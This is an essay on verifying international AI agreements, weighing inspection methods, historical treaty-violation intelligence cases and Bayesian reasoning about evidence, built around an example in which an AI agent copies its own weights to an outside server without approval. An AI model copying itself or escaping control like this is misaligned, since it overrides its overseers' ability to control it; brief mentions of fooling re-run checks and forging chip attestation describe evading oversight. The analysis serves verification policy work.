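Inspectors can test whether a training record is true by re-running part of it. They pick two consecutive checkpoints that the developer saved during training, choosing at random, then repeat the training between them and see whether they get the same result. If a record has 1,000 such segments and 10% are false, re-running 30 will expose at least one false segment about 96% of the time. If only one is false, the chance is 3%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using such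 checks to confirm a data centre's register of its work, then showing that too little computing time is left over for a hidden training run.

The re-run must happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak or cheat, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that developers might design data and code to fool a partial re-run, and list detecting such tricks as an open problem. Repeating an agent's actions also requires controlling the small variations that can make the same model give different answers.

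The third method, hardware attestation, relies on a secret key built into a chip. The chip computes a hash of the software and model it has loaded and signs it with the key, so an inspector elsewhere can check what is running without seeing it. Nvidia's AI chips already offer a version of this called Confidential Computing. But a state that extracted the key could forge the signatures, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-funded government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around chip-based checks until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to being ready for use.

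Their proposals also target projects that use thousands of chips for months. An internal test of one agent could be far smaller, so a system that reliably detected secret training runs might still miss the escape in the example case.

### What each side would learn in the example case

Suppose the developer gave the inspectorate hashes of its model and logs on the day of the test. The inspectorate now compares them with State A's files and opens the log entries for the two hours around the transfer.

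| Question | What State A learns | What the public could check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the files the agent's weights? | Yes or no | The date of the developer's hash, if the inspectorate published it at the time | That the developer hashed the model it actually ran |
| Did the agent send them? | Yes or no, and the time of the transfer | Any log entry the inspectorate publishes, against the earlier hash | That the log was true when the developer hashed it |
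| Did a person approve? | Whether the inspectorate accepted an approval | Whether the approval was in the log before the accusation | That the inspectorate understood what the person had approved |

Even the first answer is valuable to State A, because if the files match, State A knows it holds a working copy of an advanced model. It could promise to delete its copies, but nobody could verify that it had. The inspectorate should therefore take custody of the files before it announces a match, though State A may already have kept a copy.

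A failed match would be weak evidence that State A had a different model, because the same model saved in another format would have a different hash. The inspectorate would then have to compare the weights in a secure facility, and outsiders would have to trust its judgement of how similar the weights were.

### Would the accused's allies accept a sealed finding?

A finding that outsiders cannot examine may not persuade State B's allies, who would see only that an inspectorate had accused State B. How much the accusation should move them depends on how often they think the inspectorate accuses innocent developers. Suppose it correctly reports 90% of real breaches, and an ally initially puts the probability of a breach at 20%. The ally should raise that estimate to 82% if it believes the inspectorate wrongly accuses 5% of innocent developers, but only to 31% if it believes the inspectorate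 wrongly accuses 50%.

The objection therefore holds for a panel that the allies consider biased, but publishing everything would not solve the problem either. The OPCW published most of its reasoning on Ltamenah, and dozens of states still did not vote to suspend Syria's rights. Most of them abstained. Undecided states like these are a more realistic audience than the accused's closest allies.

Changing who reads the annex would probably help more. Norway and the United Kingdom expect other countries to trust a process designed by many states more than one designed by two. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from a challenge inspection team, but not nationals of their allies. An AI inspectorate could likewise invite an expert from a country friendly to State B. If that expert would sign 70% of true findings but only 2% of false ones, her signature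 would raise the ally's confidence in the finding from 20% to about 90%. If she would refuse to sign whatever the evidence, her refusal would give the ally no information.

Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If 20 experts read the annex and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. That risk may be acceptable for a company's logs, but only two or three people should read a transcript that explains how to make a biological weapon.

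## National findings on classified evidence

A sealed finding at least comes from an inspectorate that has examined the evidence. Sometimes only the accusing government has seen the evidence, which comes from its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In the example case, State A's intelligence service might report with "high confidence" that the agent copied itself, but decline to explain how it reached that conclusion.

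The United States has relied on classified evidence for several accusations about weapons. It was right about a Soviet radar and very probably right about a Russian missile. It was almost certainly wrong about a supposed poison called "yellow rain". It was also wrong about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that error helped start a war.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because radars in the interior could guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It pointed toward the northeast Soviet border, almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

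The United States kept its satellite images secret but announced where the radar was and which way it faced, and the Soviet Union disputed neither. They disagreed about the radar's purpose. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty exempted. American officials replied that it looked almost identical to radars the Soviet Union admitted using for early warning.

The first US report, in January 1984, called the Soviet radar in Siberia "almost certainly" a violation. Kaplan (1985) notes in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* that it accused the Soviets outright of violating five other treaty provisions, so "almost certainly" conveyed real doubt. Later reports called the radar a violation without that qualifier.

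In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress visit the radar site for four hours. The visitors announced that the radar did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The treaty restricts where a state may "deploy" such a radar, and this one was unfinished. A red line against "deploying" a self-copying agent would lead to the same argument over whether an internal test counts as deployment.

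The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reports that the few Soviets who discussed the radar privately called it an embarrassment, and that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the job legally. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty. American officials had also suspected that it was part of a nationwide missile defence. That suspicion was probably wrong, since later Soviet accounts indicate that the radar was for early warning.

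### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins against Hmong villages in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Perry Robinson, 2008) calls this a "discredited allegation". Refugees had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill. The first physical evidence was a leaf and a stem containing mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi (Pringle, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*). The Soviet Union denied the charge and suggested the toxins had natural causes.

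Independent scientists then examined the yellow spots and found them full of pollen grains, which were hollow, as they are after a bee digests them. The toxin levels on the spotted leaves were not significantly higher than on other plants in the region, according to Distillations. Toxins on a leaf were therefore weak evidence of an attack, because unsprayed leaves could contain them too. The biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley went to Thailand and found signs that local honeybees defecate in large groups, which would explain a yellow shower.

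Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had produced a medically authenticated victim, a canister or a munition, although the alleged attacks were said to have killed tens of thousands of people. A State Department official answered that there was "a substantial body of evidence collected from other means and methods", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*. Outsiders could not check that evidence. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues asked governments to publish their unreleased laboratory studies, and it later emerged that American and British military laboratories had failed to find the toxins in samples they tested. The US government had announced the positive results first, which made the physical evidence look much stronger than it was.

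Bee droppings do not explain everything the refugees reported. Many had fled real attacks and were ill, but neither the attacks nor the illnesses show that a toxin weapon was used. The United States has never withdrawn its allegation.

In December 1985 President Reagan reported that the Soviet Union "has violated" the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons, and had "likely violated" a treaty on nuclear tests. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* quotes the passage. The report used the words "has violated" for both the ABM Treaty and the Geneva Protocol, although the ABM finding concerned a building that satellites could photograph and the Geneva Protocol finding relied heavily on yellow rain. The finding on biological weapons was correct, but for another reason. Moscow had a large secret biological weapons programme,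 which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

### The missile Washington would not name

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States declared in a public report that Russia had violated the treaty by testing such a missile. The report did not identify the missile or cite any evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), although officials had briefed Congress on their concerns since late 2011. An official told Arms Control Today that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the assessment.

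The United States may have taken six years from the first missile tests to find that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests either that American agencies disagreed about the missile's capability or that the missile did not fly beyond 500 km until a later test. Either would be a good reason to wait.

Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself. It also complained that Washington had offered no details, according to Woolf (2014). This was awkward for Washington because other governments could not tell whether Russia was evading a clear question or had never been asked one.

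The United States published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but insisted that it complied with the INF Treaty. The United States released more evidence a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats explained that Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and to shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft, but testing the same missile from a mobile ground launcher showed that it was also intended for ground launch.

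The Dutch government said it could independently confirm the violation, and NATO's members jointly endorsed the charge in December 2018. In January 2019, Russia claimed that the missile's range was only 480 km and displayed its launch canister, but the display could not establish how far the missile flew.

The American finding about Russia's 9M729 missile was very probably right, though no neutral inspector ever tested it. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had fired the missile at it more than 20 times, and that one had flown over 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its word alone is not conclusive, but others can examine missile debris and radar tracks.

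### What the October 2002 estimate claimed

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a much larger nuclear programme than American intelligence had suspected. Iraq revealed further secrets after Hussein Kamel defected. It obstructed the inspectors until they left in 1998 and never fully accounted for its old chemical and biological weapons.

American agencies therefore had good reason to suspect Iraq when senators asked in September 2002 for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. They produced it in about three weeks. The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

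US intelligence agencies had expressed "high confidence" in their assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and "moderate confidence" in those of its nuclear programme. Nearly all of these assessments were wrong, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb.

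The estimate included three dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a nuclear programme, and called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, doubted that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for delivering germs or chemicals.

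The agencies' agreement about the nuclear programme was also weaker than the phrase "most agencies" suggested. The CIA would not have reached its conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases, the regrouping of Iraqi scientists and the reports about African uranium. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other evidence would have had no grounds for the conclusion.

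### The aluminium tubes

The tubes were 81 mm wide and made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but that showed little about what Iraq intended. They would have been a poor choice, since a national laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. But they had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

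The Army's experts on conventional weapons called rockets a "highly unlikely" use for the tubes, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, even though the Energy Department had published them a year earlier. When a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also dismissed Iraq's explanation as a "cover story".

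The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Some of its findings fit this conclusion poorly. For example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality domestic tubes while still seeking expensive ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

### Curveball

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, whom American officials codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him. That service regarded itself as a "conduit" and did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth.

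There were warnings about the source. An American official who met him once, in May 2000, noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories took, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

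The estimate attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but three of the four had supplied only one report each. The Pentagon had already declared one of those three a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report. Another withdrew his story in 2003. A foreign service would not let American officials learn who had provided the information from the third of these sources.

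In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, and a weapons analyst defended him as detailed and technically accurate. The CIA's written summary of their meeting played down the officer's doubts. The Silberman-Robb commission found that criticism of Curveball became milder as it moved up the CIA's hierarchy. Several senior officials said they could not remember hearing it.

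The CIA did not question the Iraqi defector known as Curveball directly until March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said mobile weapons laboratories had used. He had also claimed to witness an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. The agency concluded that he had invented his story, probably to obtain asylum.

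### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. An Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that supposedly documented the deal in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted they were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them for months.

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, citing British intelligence. When the IAEA received the supporting documents, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. They contained misspelled words, wrong official titles and a reference to an outdated law. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

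The Butler review of 2004 defended the British claim because British intelligence had other reports that Iraqi officials had gone to Niger to seek uranium. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Even if Butler was right, a visit to seek uranium is much weaker evidence of a nuclear programme than a signed contract for 500 tons.

### Caveats lost on the way to the public

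Three days after the secret estimate, the CIA published a similar account for the public, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public paper left out "We judge that". According to the Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, intelligence officials later told Senate staff that they removed "we judge" and "we assess" for stylistic reasons, because the paper was to represent the whole government. Whatever the motive, the change removed the signal to readers that these were judgements rather than observed facts.

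The public paper came only partly from the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, identifies a draft from July 2002, before senators had requested the estimate. A government is unlikely to welcome its analysts' doubts if it starts writing its public case before they have finished assessing the evidence.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, promising "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". He and his staff had spent days removing doubtful material, and he acknowledged the dispute about the tubes. But nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball, or that another of his four sources on mobile laboratories was a known fabricator.

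### What the inspectors reported

UN and IAEA inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, said in January that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament. By mid-February his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found only a few empty chemical munitions. He noted that Iraq had not accounted for 1,000 tons of chemical agent, but warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist".

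Three days after Powell's speech, inspectors searched the site where Curveball had placed the mobile laboratories. They found the wall and no sign of biological weapons. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. He said that the Niger documents were not authentic and that the tubes were probably for rockets. Blix asked for months more to finish his work, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

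The inspections had confirmed one American claim. Iraq's own test records showed that its Al-Samoud 2 missile had flown further than the 150 km the UN allowed, and in March Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision. The Silberman-Robb commission called the missile range almost the only thing the agencies got right.

### How the estimate went wrong

The agencies treated a reasonable suspicion as an established fact. The commission says that analysts "shifted the burden of proof", requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Iraq had a legal duty to account for them, and its failure to do so justified a finding of noncompliance, but not the claim that it still had hundreds of tons of chemical agent.

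**Gaps read as concealment.** One CIA memorandum argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden", referring to the mobile laboratories and an earlier UN inspectorate. This cannot be right. If finding a laboratory would have made the claim more probable, failing to find one must have made it less probable, at least slightly. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the laboratories existed, and a 50% chance that a search would find them if they did. After a fruitless search, the probability should fall to

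(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 67%

Curveball's reports on biological weapons also influenced the finding on chemical weapons. Some analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme, but concluded that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. One source therefore supported two findings that appeared to corroborate each other. Western intelligence services also exchanged reports without identifying the sources, so several governments could seem to confirm a claim that they had all heard from the same person.

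The finding that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production relied mainly on satellite images of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons. Analysts reasoned that the trucks were a sign of chemical weapons, that the number of trips showed the army already had them, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production. They did not carry the uncertainty in each step through to the conclusion. Even if each step was 80% likely given the one before, the chance that all three were correct would be only about 51%. Analysts also did not know that the United States had greatly increased its photography of the sites, so much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from having more pictures.

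In January 2003 another estimate repeated that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. The Butler review expressed surprise that British officials did not reassess their intelligence as the inspectors kept finding nothing. Britain's Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that officials had never examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons left.

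Whether politicians caused these errors remains disputed. The Silberman-Robb commission, which mainly examined the intelligence agencies, found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements, though an Energy Department analyst admitted that his department had not wanted to contradict the nuclear finding before a war. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that a Senate committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence and found in 2008 that several of their claims had no support in it. Both conclusions can be true, since the analysts were wrong and some politicians went further than the analysts had.

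### What separated the sound findings from the unsound

| | Krasnoyarsk | Yellow rain | INF missile | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | "Almost certainly", then "has violated" | Stated as fact | "High confidence" | "High confidence", or "moderate" on nuclear weapons |
| Early public evidence | Location and direction | Plant and medical samples | Almost none | Details of the tubes, selected images and intercepts |
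| Evidence withheld | Satellite images | Other intelligence, negative laboratory results | Flight-test data | Sources' identities and doubts about them |
| The accused's answer | It tracks satellites | The toxins are natural | Its range is under 500 km | The tubes are for rockets, and the weapons are gone |
| Outcome | Soviet admission | Charge discredited but never withdrawn | Russia still denies it | No stockpiles or active programmes found |

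The amount of evidence a government keeps secret is not a reliable guide to whether its finding is sound. The United States published less evidence for its 2014 finding on the INF missile, which held up, than for its yellow rain finding, which did not. Its stated confidence was no more reliable, since it expressed "high confidence" both in the missile finding and in its mistaken finding that Iraq had biological weapons. Intelligence agencies have since adopted fixed scales for such terms, but these scales cannot correct a judgement based on fabricated testimony.

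Each of the two sound findings concerned a single object, and few steps separated the observation from the breach. A radar in the wrong place broke the ABM Treaty unless it tracked satellites. A missile launched from the ground that flew too far broke the INF Treaty unless it was meant for ships or aircraft. In both cases the US government had evidence against the innocent explanation. The government made the yellow rain accusation before it had established how much toxin was normal on local plants. In the Iraq case, the CIA refused to look up the rocket that would have explained the tubes.

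Details that emerged later strengthened the case about the missile, while later independent checks weakened the cases about yellow rain and Iraq. A tribunal could therefore ask an accuser what further evidence it expected to find, and whether that evidence turned up. These are only four cases, however, and such patterns are easier to see in hindsight.

State A might be able to give the server's address, the time of the transfer and the hash of the files without revealing how it found them. The tribunal should also ask, in private if necessary, how many independent sources State A has, whether anyone has questioned them directly, and which of its own agencies disagree. If State A can say only how confident it is, other states cannot tell whether its case resembles the missile or the mobile laboratories.

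### When the accuser is right

A correct finding did not make either accused state comply. The Soviet Union kept building the Krasnoyarsk radar, which appeared complete from the outside in 1986, according to the White House's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. It agreed to dismantle the radar only in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. The United States had refused to sign such a treaty while the radar stood.

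Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729 missile when the State Department (2018) declared a "material breach" of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, meaning a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend it. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019, which left the United States free to build its own.

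## Combining evidence and stating confidence

State A will probably have several pieces of evidence that each leave room for doubt, rather than a single decisive one. The tribunal then has to work out how strong the evidence is as a whole and tell other governments how sure it is.

### Three items of evidence

Suppose State A brings three items:

- Two laboratories repeated the developer's test, and in both the agent sometimes copied itself without approval. This result is 5 times as probable if the accusation is true as if it is false.
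- An extract from the developer's log attributes the transfer to the agent. Its likelihood ratio is 20.
- An engineer says that the agent escaped. She was not on duty during the test, so her account has a likelihood ratio of only 4, well below the 30 used earlier for an insider.

These figures are invented, like the prior of 2%. To combine them, the tribunal multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 49, by each ratio, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes:

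(1/49) × 5 × 20 × 4 = 400/49 ≈ 8.2

Odds of 8.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 89%. The log extract is the strongest piece of evidence, but alone it would have raised the probability to only 29%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent. If the engineer supplied the log extract and knows only what she read in it, her testimony adds nothing, the odds fall to 100/49, and the probability falls from 89% to about 67%. Both probabilities exceed the illustrative thresholds set earlier for an inspection (10%) and sanctions (50%), but neither reaches the threshold for deleting the model (90%).

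The extract may also be weaker evidence if it came from her. The ratio of 20 would result if such an extract turned up in 60% of real breaches and 3% of other cases. If the possibility of forgery raises the 3% to 6%, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability of a breach falls to just over 50%.

### Evidence counted twice

Sally Clark's two baby sons died suddenly in England in the 1990s, and prosecutors charged her with murder. A paediatrician testified that the chance of one unexplained cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. That calculation assumes the deaths were independent, but the same genes or surroundings could have put both children at risk. The jury also needed to know how rare it is for a mother to kill two babies, since that explanation was improbable too. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the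 conviction.

The three items in the example case could overlap in less obvious ways. If the laboratories got the test instructions from the engineer, a forgery could distort their results too. If her tip led State A to make its accusation, and the tribunal chose a higher prior because State A had singled out this developer, her tip has already influenced the prior.

One precaution is to assess each new item of evidence in light of those already counted, as Mortera and Dawid (2008) recommend in *Probability and evidence*. After reading the log, the tribunal would ask how much more probable the engineer's account is if the agent escaped than if it did not, *given the log's contents*. It can also assess closely connected items as a group, an approach Lazic (2026) supports in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*.

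When many pieces of evidence are connected, a tribunal could use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which facts and pieces of evidence depend on each other. Each point in the diagram has a table of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that Fenton and Neil built for the Clark case. The incriminating evidence from the trial raised the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. Adding the later discovery that the first son had been ill lowered it to less than 0.5%. A careful calculation can therefore be badly wrong if an important piece of evidence is missing.

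### How much the inputs matter

The table shows how the probability of a breach changes with the prior, the insider's independence and the likelihood ratios.

| Prior | All three items independent | Insider supplied the log | Independent, but every ratio halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 89% | 67% | 51% |
| 10% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

Every figure is above the 10% threshold for an inspection, so tribunal members could agree to inspect without agreeing on a prior. They could not do the same for sanctions, because two of the figures are below 50% and one is barely above it.

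Some legal scholars, notably Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, think this kind of arithmetic misdescribes legal proof. In their view, courts compare whole explanations and choose the more plausible one. Lazic argues the two approaches are compatible, because the task is to compare explanations and probability is one way to do that consistently.

That seems right, as long as the comparison includes every serious explanation. Suppose the odds of 8.2 to 1 compared an escape only with the developer's claim that it was a backup. If theft by an outsider were as probable as a backup, the probability of an escape would fall from 89% to 80%. Lazic expects the defence to offer a specific alternative, which suits a trial between two parties. An inspectorate should also consider explanations that neither side has offered.

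### Three elements at 90%

State A has to prove three elements, namely that the files are the agent's weights, that the agent sent them, and that no person approved the copying. If the tribunal is 90% sure of each and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

A tribunal that required 90% certainty for each element would therefore declare a breach that was only 73% probable.

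Courts usually treat a claim as proven once each of its elements is proven. This is practical because the parties know what they must prove and a losing accuser learns which element failed. But each element can be more likely than not even when the claim as a whole is probably false. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this discrepancy to argue that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability.

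The discrepancy is often smaller in practice because elements are rarely independent. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz, 2017) develops this point. Suppose the files are 90% likely to be the agent's weights. If they are, the agent is 95% likely to have sent them, and if it did, it is 95% likely that nobody approved the transfer. The probability that all three are true is then about 81%.

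Supporters of probability in law have proposed several solutions. Cheng would compare the accuser's whole claim with each alternative separately. If the claim has three independent elements, each 90% likely, its probability is 73%. The most probable alternatives, in which exactly one element is false, have a probability of about 8% each, so State A would win easily.

But State A would also win if each element were only 70% probable, because its claim would have a probability of 34% and no alternative would exceed 15%. The tribunal would then declare a breach that was almost twice as likely to be false as true. Urbaniak similarly objects that the alternatives together may be more probable than the claim.

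An AI tribunal would do better to estimate the probability of the whole claim from all the evidence, and to publish it along with a probability for each element. To be 90% sure of a claim with three independent elements, the tribunal would have to be about 96.5% sure of each.

The calculation that gave 89% could also hide an unproven element. An agent carrying out an approved backup would leave the same transfer command in the log as one that escaped. If the ratio of 20 measures only whether the agent or an engineer sent the files, State A still needs evidence that nobody approved the transfer.

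### Likelihood and confidence

A tribunal that publishes a probability in words must define those words. It could adapt any of three existing scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the terms set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203. British agencies use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

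| IPCC | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% |
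| Very likely, 90–100% | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to just under 100% |

A probability of 67% is "likely" on all three scales, but 89% is "very likely" under ICD 203, "highly likely" on the British scale and only "likely" on the IPCC's. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that NATO's 2016 scale uses "highly likely" for anything above 90%. A British official and a NATO official could therefore use the same phrase for ranges that don't overlap.

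Confidence is separate from likelihood. A tribunal might put the probability of a breach at 50% because it has a great deal of evidence on both sides, or because it has almost none. One new document would probably shift its estimate much more in the second case.

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat these levels as probabilities, and tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

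The UK government rates confidence at one of three levels, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The US intelligence directive ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they cannot write "high confidence that an escape is likely".

These systems have not removed the confusion. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, but ICD 203 did not define its confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) notes that critics have complained that IPCC authors apply their scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales are unclear. A tribunal should therefore state both its confidence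 level and the reasons for it.

### What readers think the words mean

One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers also tend to interpret terms like this as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, underestimating high probabilities and overestimating low ones. The seriousness of the event can also affect how readers interpret them, which is a particular concern when the event is an escaped AI agent.

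Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether adding numerical ranges to probability words helps readers interpret them as intended. They showed 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, while others could follow a link to the ICD 203 table, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets in the sentence. On average, answers overlapped with the official range by 66% with brackets and 32% with words alone. Neither the link nor the hover text made a substantial difference.

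Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, considered this measure too harsh. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would have scored only 60%, although that range falls within the official one. Under a measure that did not penalise narrower ranges, the average scores rose to 82% with brackets, about 60% with the link or hover text, and 51% with words alone.

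Brackets were therefore the best format on both measures. Participants who saw the brackets could score well by repeating the numbers in them, so the experiment doesn't show that they would make better decisions. Still, a tribunal should print the number in the sentence, because readers often ignore a separate table. In an earlier experiment with IPCC statements, participants followed the link to the table only one time in eight.

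The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and an exact figure would make them seem too precise. That is a good reason to give a range rather than a single number, but not to leave numbers out. American military intelligence was already experimenting with percentages in two of its main publications in January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA.

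### Courts have to decide

One objection to publishing a probability is that the agent either escaped or didn't, and the tribunal has to say which. It cannot hold State B 67% responsible. Publishing one would also help State B if it lost, since it could say that even the tribunal saw a one-in-three chance that nothing had happened.

The probability describes the evidence rather than the event, so it makes sense even when the event is in the past. A graded report can come before a yes-or-no decision. For example, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported that sarin was "very likely" used at Ltamenah, and member states later voted on what to do. An AI inspectorate could report a probability of 67%, and the court or council could then decide whether that met its standard. State B would quote the remaining doubt, but it would have a stronger complaint if the tribunal had hidden that doubt.

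A yes-or-no decision also lets the court require more than a high probability. In one well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. A prisoner chosen at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but convicting him on that basis alone seems wrong. One explanation is that such convictions give people no reason to obey the law, because those who obeyed it would be just as likely to be convicted.

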